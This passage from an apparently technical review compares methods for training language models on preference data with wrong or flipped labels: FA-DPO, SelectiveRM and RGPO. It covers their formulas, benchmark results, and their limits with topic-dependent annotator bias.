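Some methods assume that wrong labels follow a pattern that an algorithm can recognise. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes flipping-aware direct preference optimisation, or FA-DPO. Let p be the policy's probability that the labelled winner is the better response, and ε the estimated probability that something reversed the label. The probability of the observed label is then

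(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

A small model estimates ε from features of the pair, such as the responses' lengths and how predictable their text is. FA-DPO alternates between training this model and training the policy. When p = 0.5, an estimate of ε = 0.1 makes the update 80% as strong as in ordinary training. At ε = 0.5 there is no update, and at ε = 0.9 it is 80% as strong in the opposite direction. FA-DPO can therefore learn the correct ranking from reversed labels if it estimates ε accurately.

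Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the formula unchanged, so the formula alone cannot distinguish the two solutions. The paper's theorems do not resolve this ambiguity, because one assumes the correct flip rates and the other assumes the correct preferences. FA-DPO first trains the policy on the labels as they are, in the hope that it will learn the general pattern before it fits the errors. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, omitting this warm-up reduced accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0%.

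To test systematic reversal, the researchers calculated a flip probability for each pair from its features and reversed every label for which this exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the calculation so that 10% to 40% of the pairs were reversed. The table gives accuracy on clean test comparisons when 40% were reversed.

| Model and data | Ordinary training | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
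| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

These large gains show that a method without clean labels can sometimes repair a reversed region. But the conditions were favourable, because at least 60% of the labels were still correct and the errors depended on the kinds of feature that FA-DPO is designed to use. In the runs with added errors, it used only features based on length. Political questions may have no distinctive length, so the same model could miss a bias that affects only them.

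The features also ignore the order of the responses. Suppose an annotator always prefers the longer response, and the longer response is worse in half of the pairs with a large difference in length. Those labels are wrong, but the features record only the average length and the size of the difference, so FA-DPO can at best estimate ε = 0.5 for all the pairs with a large difference and ignore them.

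### Discarding labels that contradict similar examples

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, assume that similar responses should have similar labels. Their method, SelectiveRM, performed best among the methods without clean labels in the CleanRM comparison. Like CleanRM, it uses optimal transport to match examples that are close in meaning and label, but it matches the labelled examples with the reward model's own predictions. It leaves out the examples that match worst, and decides how many to leave out using Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels likely to be wrong. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 47.8% in SHP, another preference data set. It can flag honest disagreement as error and can miss a bias that most annotators share.

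With 20% of the labels in each class flipped, SelectiveRM explained more of the variation in clean test labels than ordinary training did. R² rose from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.461 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method reached 0.275, 0.456 and 0.752. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, its HarmBench safety score rose from 0.727 with ordinary reward training to 0.745 with SelectiveRM.

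These tests used fixed flip rates of 5% to 20% for each class and did not include a topic on which most labels were wrong. On such a topic, SelectiveRM could remove the correct minority, as could other methods that discard improbable labels. Suppose 80% of the labels on a group of similar political answers are positive, all of those positive labels are wrong, and the reward model predicts 0.8. With the loss that Pan and colleagues use, the label's part of the matching cost is 0.22 for a positive label and 1.61 for a negative one, so the method would tend to discard the correct negative labels first.

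The theory does not exclude this. Pan and colleagues bound the error on the selected examples by the matching cost plus a term for the wrong labels that remain. They argue that selection makes this second term much smaller, but their argument assumes that correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, which they acknowledge may fail when errors resemble clean data in their regularity. The proof also requires a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, but their implementation uses binary cross-entropy, which has neither property.

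### Giving more weight to agreement

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, rely on agreement between annotators. Their method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), uses a Dawid–Skene model to estimate the true preferences and each annotator's reliability. It discards pairs that it classifies as ties. For the others, it measures how strongly the annotators agree, with more reliable annotators counting for more:

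s = 1 − H,

where H is the entropy of the weighted vote, a measure of disagreement that runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The training weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a setting. With λ = 1 and five equally reliable annotators, a 5–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote gets 0.51. RGPO therefore reduces the influence of contested pairs but does not remove it, since no weight falls below 0.5.

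Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators in MultiPref and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so they used each rating's position in the list as a substitute. On MultiPref, adding RGPO to direct preference optimisation raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 50.8% to 52.0% on AlpacaEval 2 but fell from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard.

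Part of the benefit may come from removing ambiguous pairs. RGPO classified 29.0% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12.3% under equal voting. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the pairs that annotators were least confident about, which gave smaller gains of 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.5 on Arena-Hard.

These experiments used real disagreement, which is more realistic than artificial flips, but they had no known reversal and no true preference to compare with RGPO's estimates. The two benchmarks rely on AI judges, which may share the annotators' biases.

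RGPO is also poorly suited to bias that depends on the topic, because it uses one table of error rates per annotator for all prompts. If four of five equally weighted annotators prefer a flattering political answer, RGPO trains the policy towards it with a weight of 0.64. If all five prefer it, the weight rises to 0.88, the highest possible at this setting.
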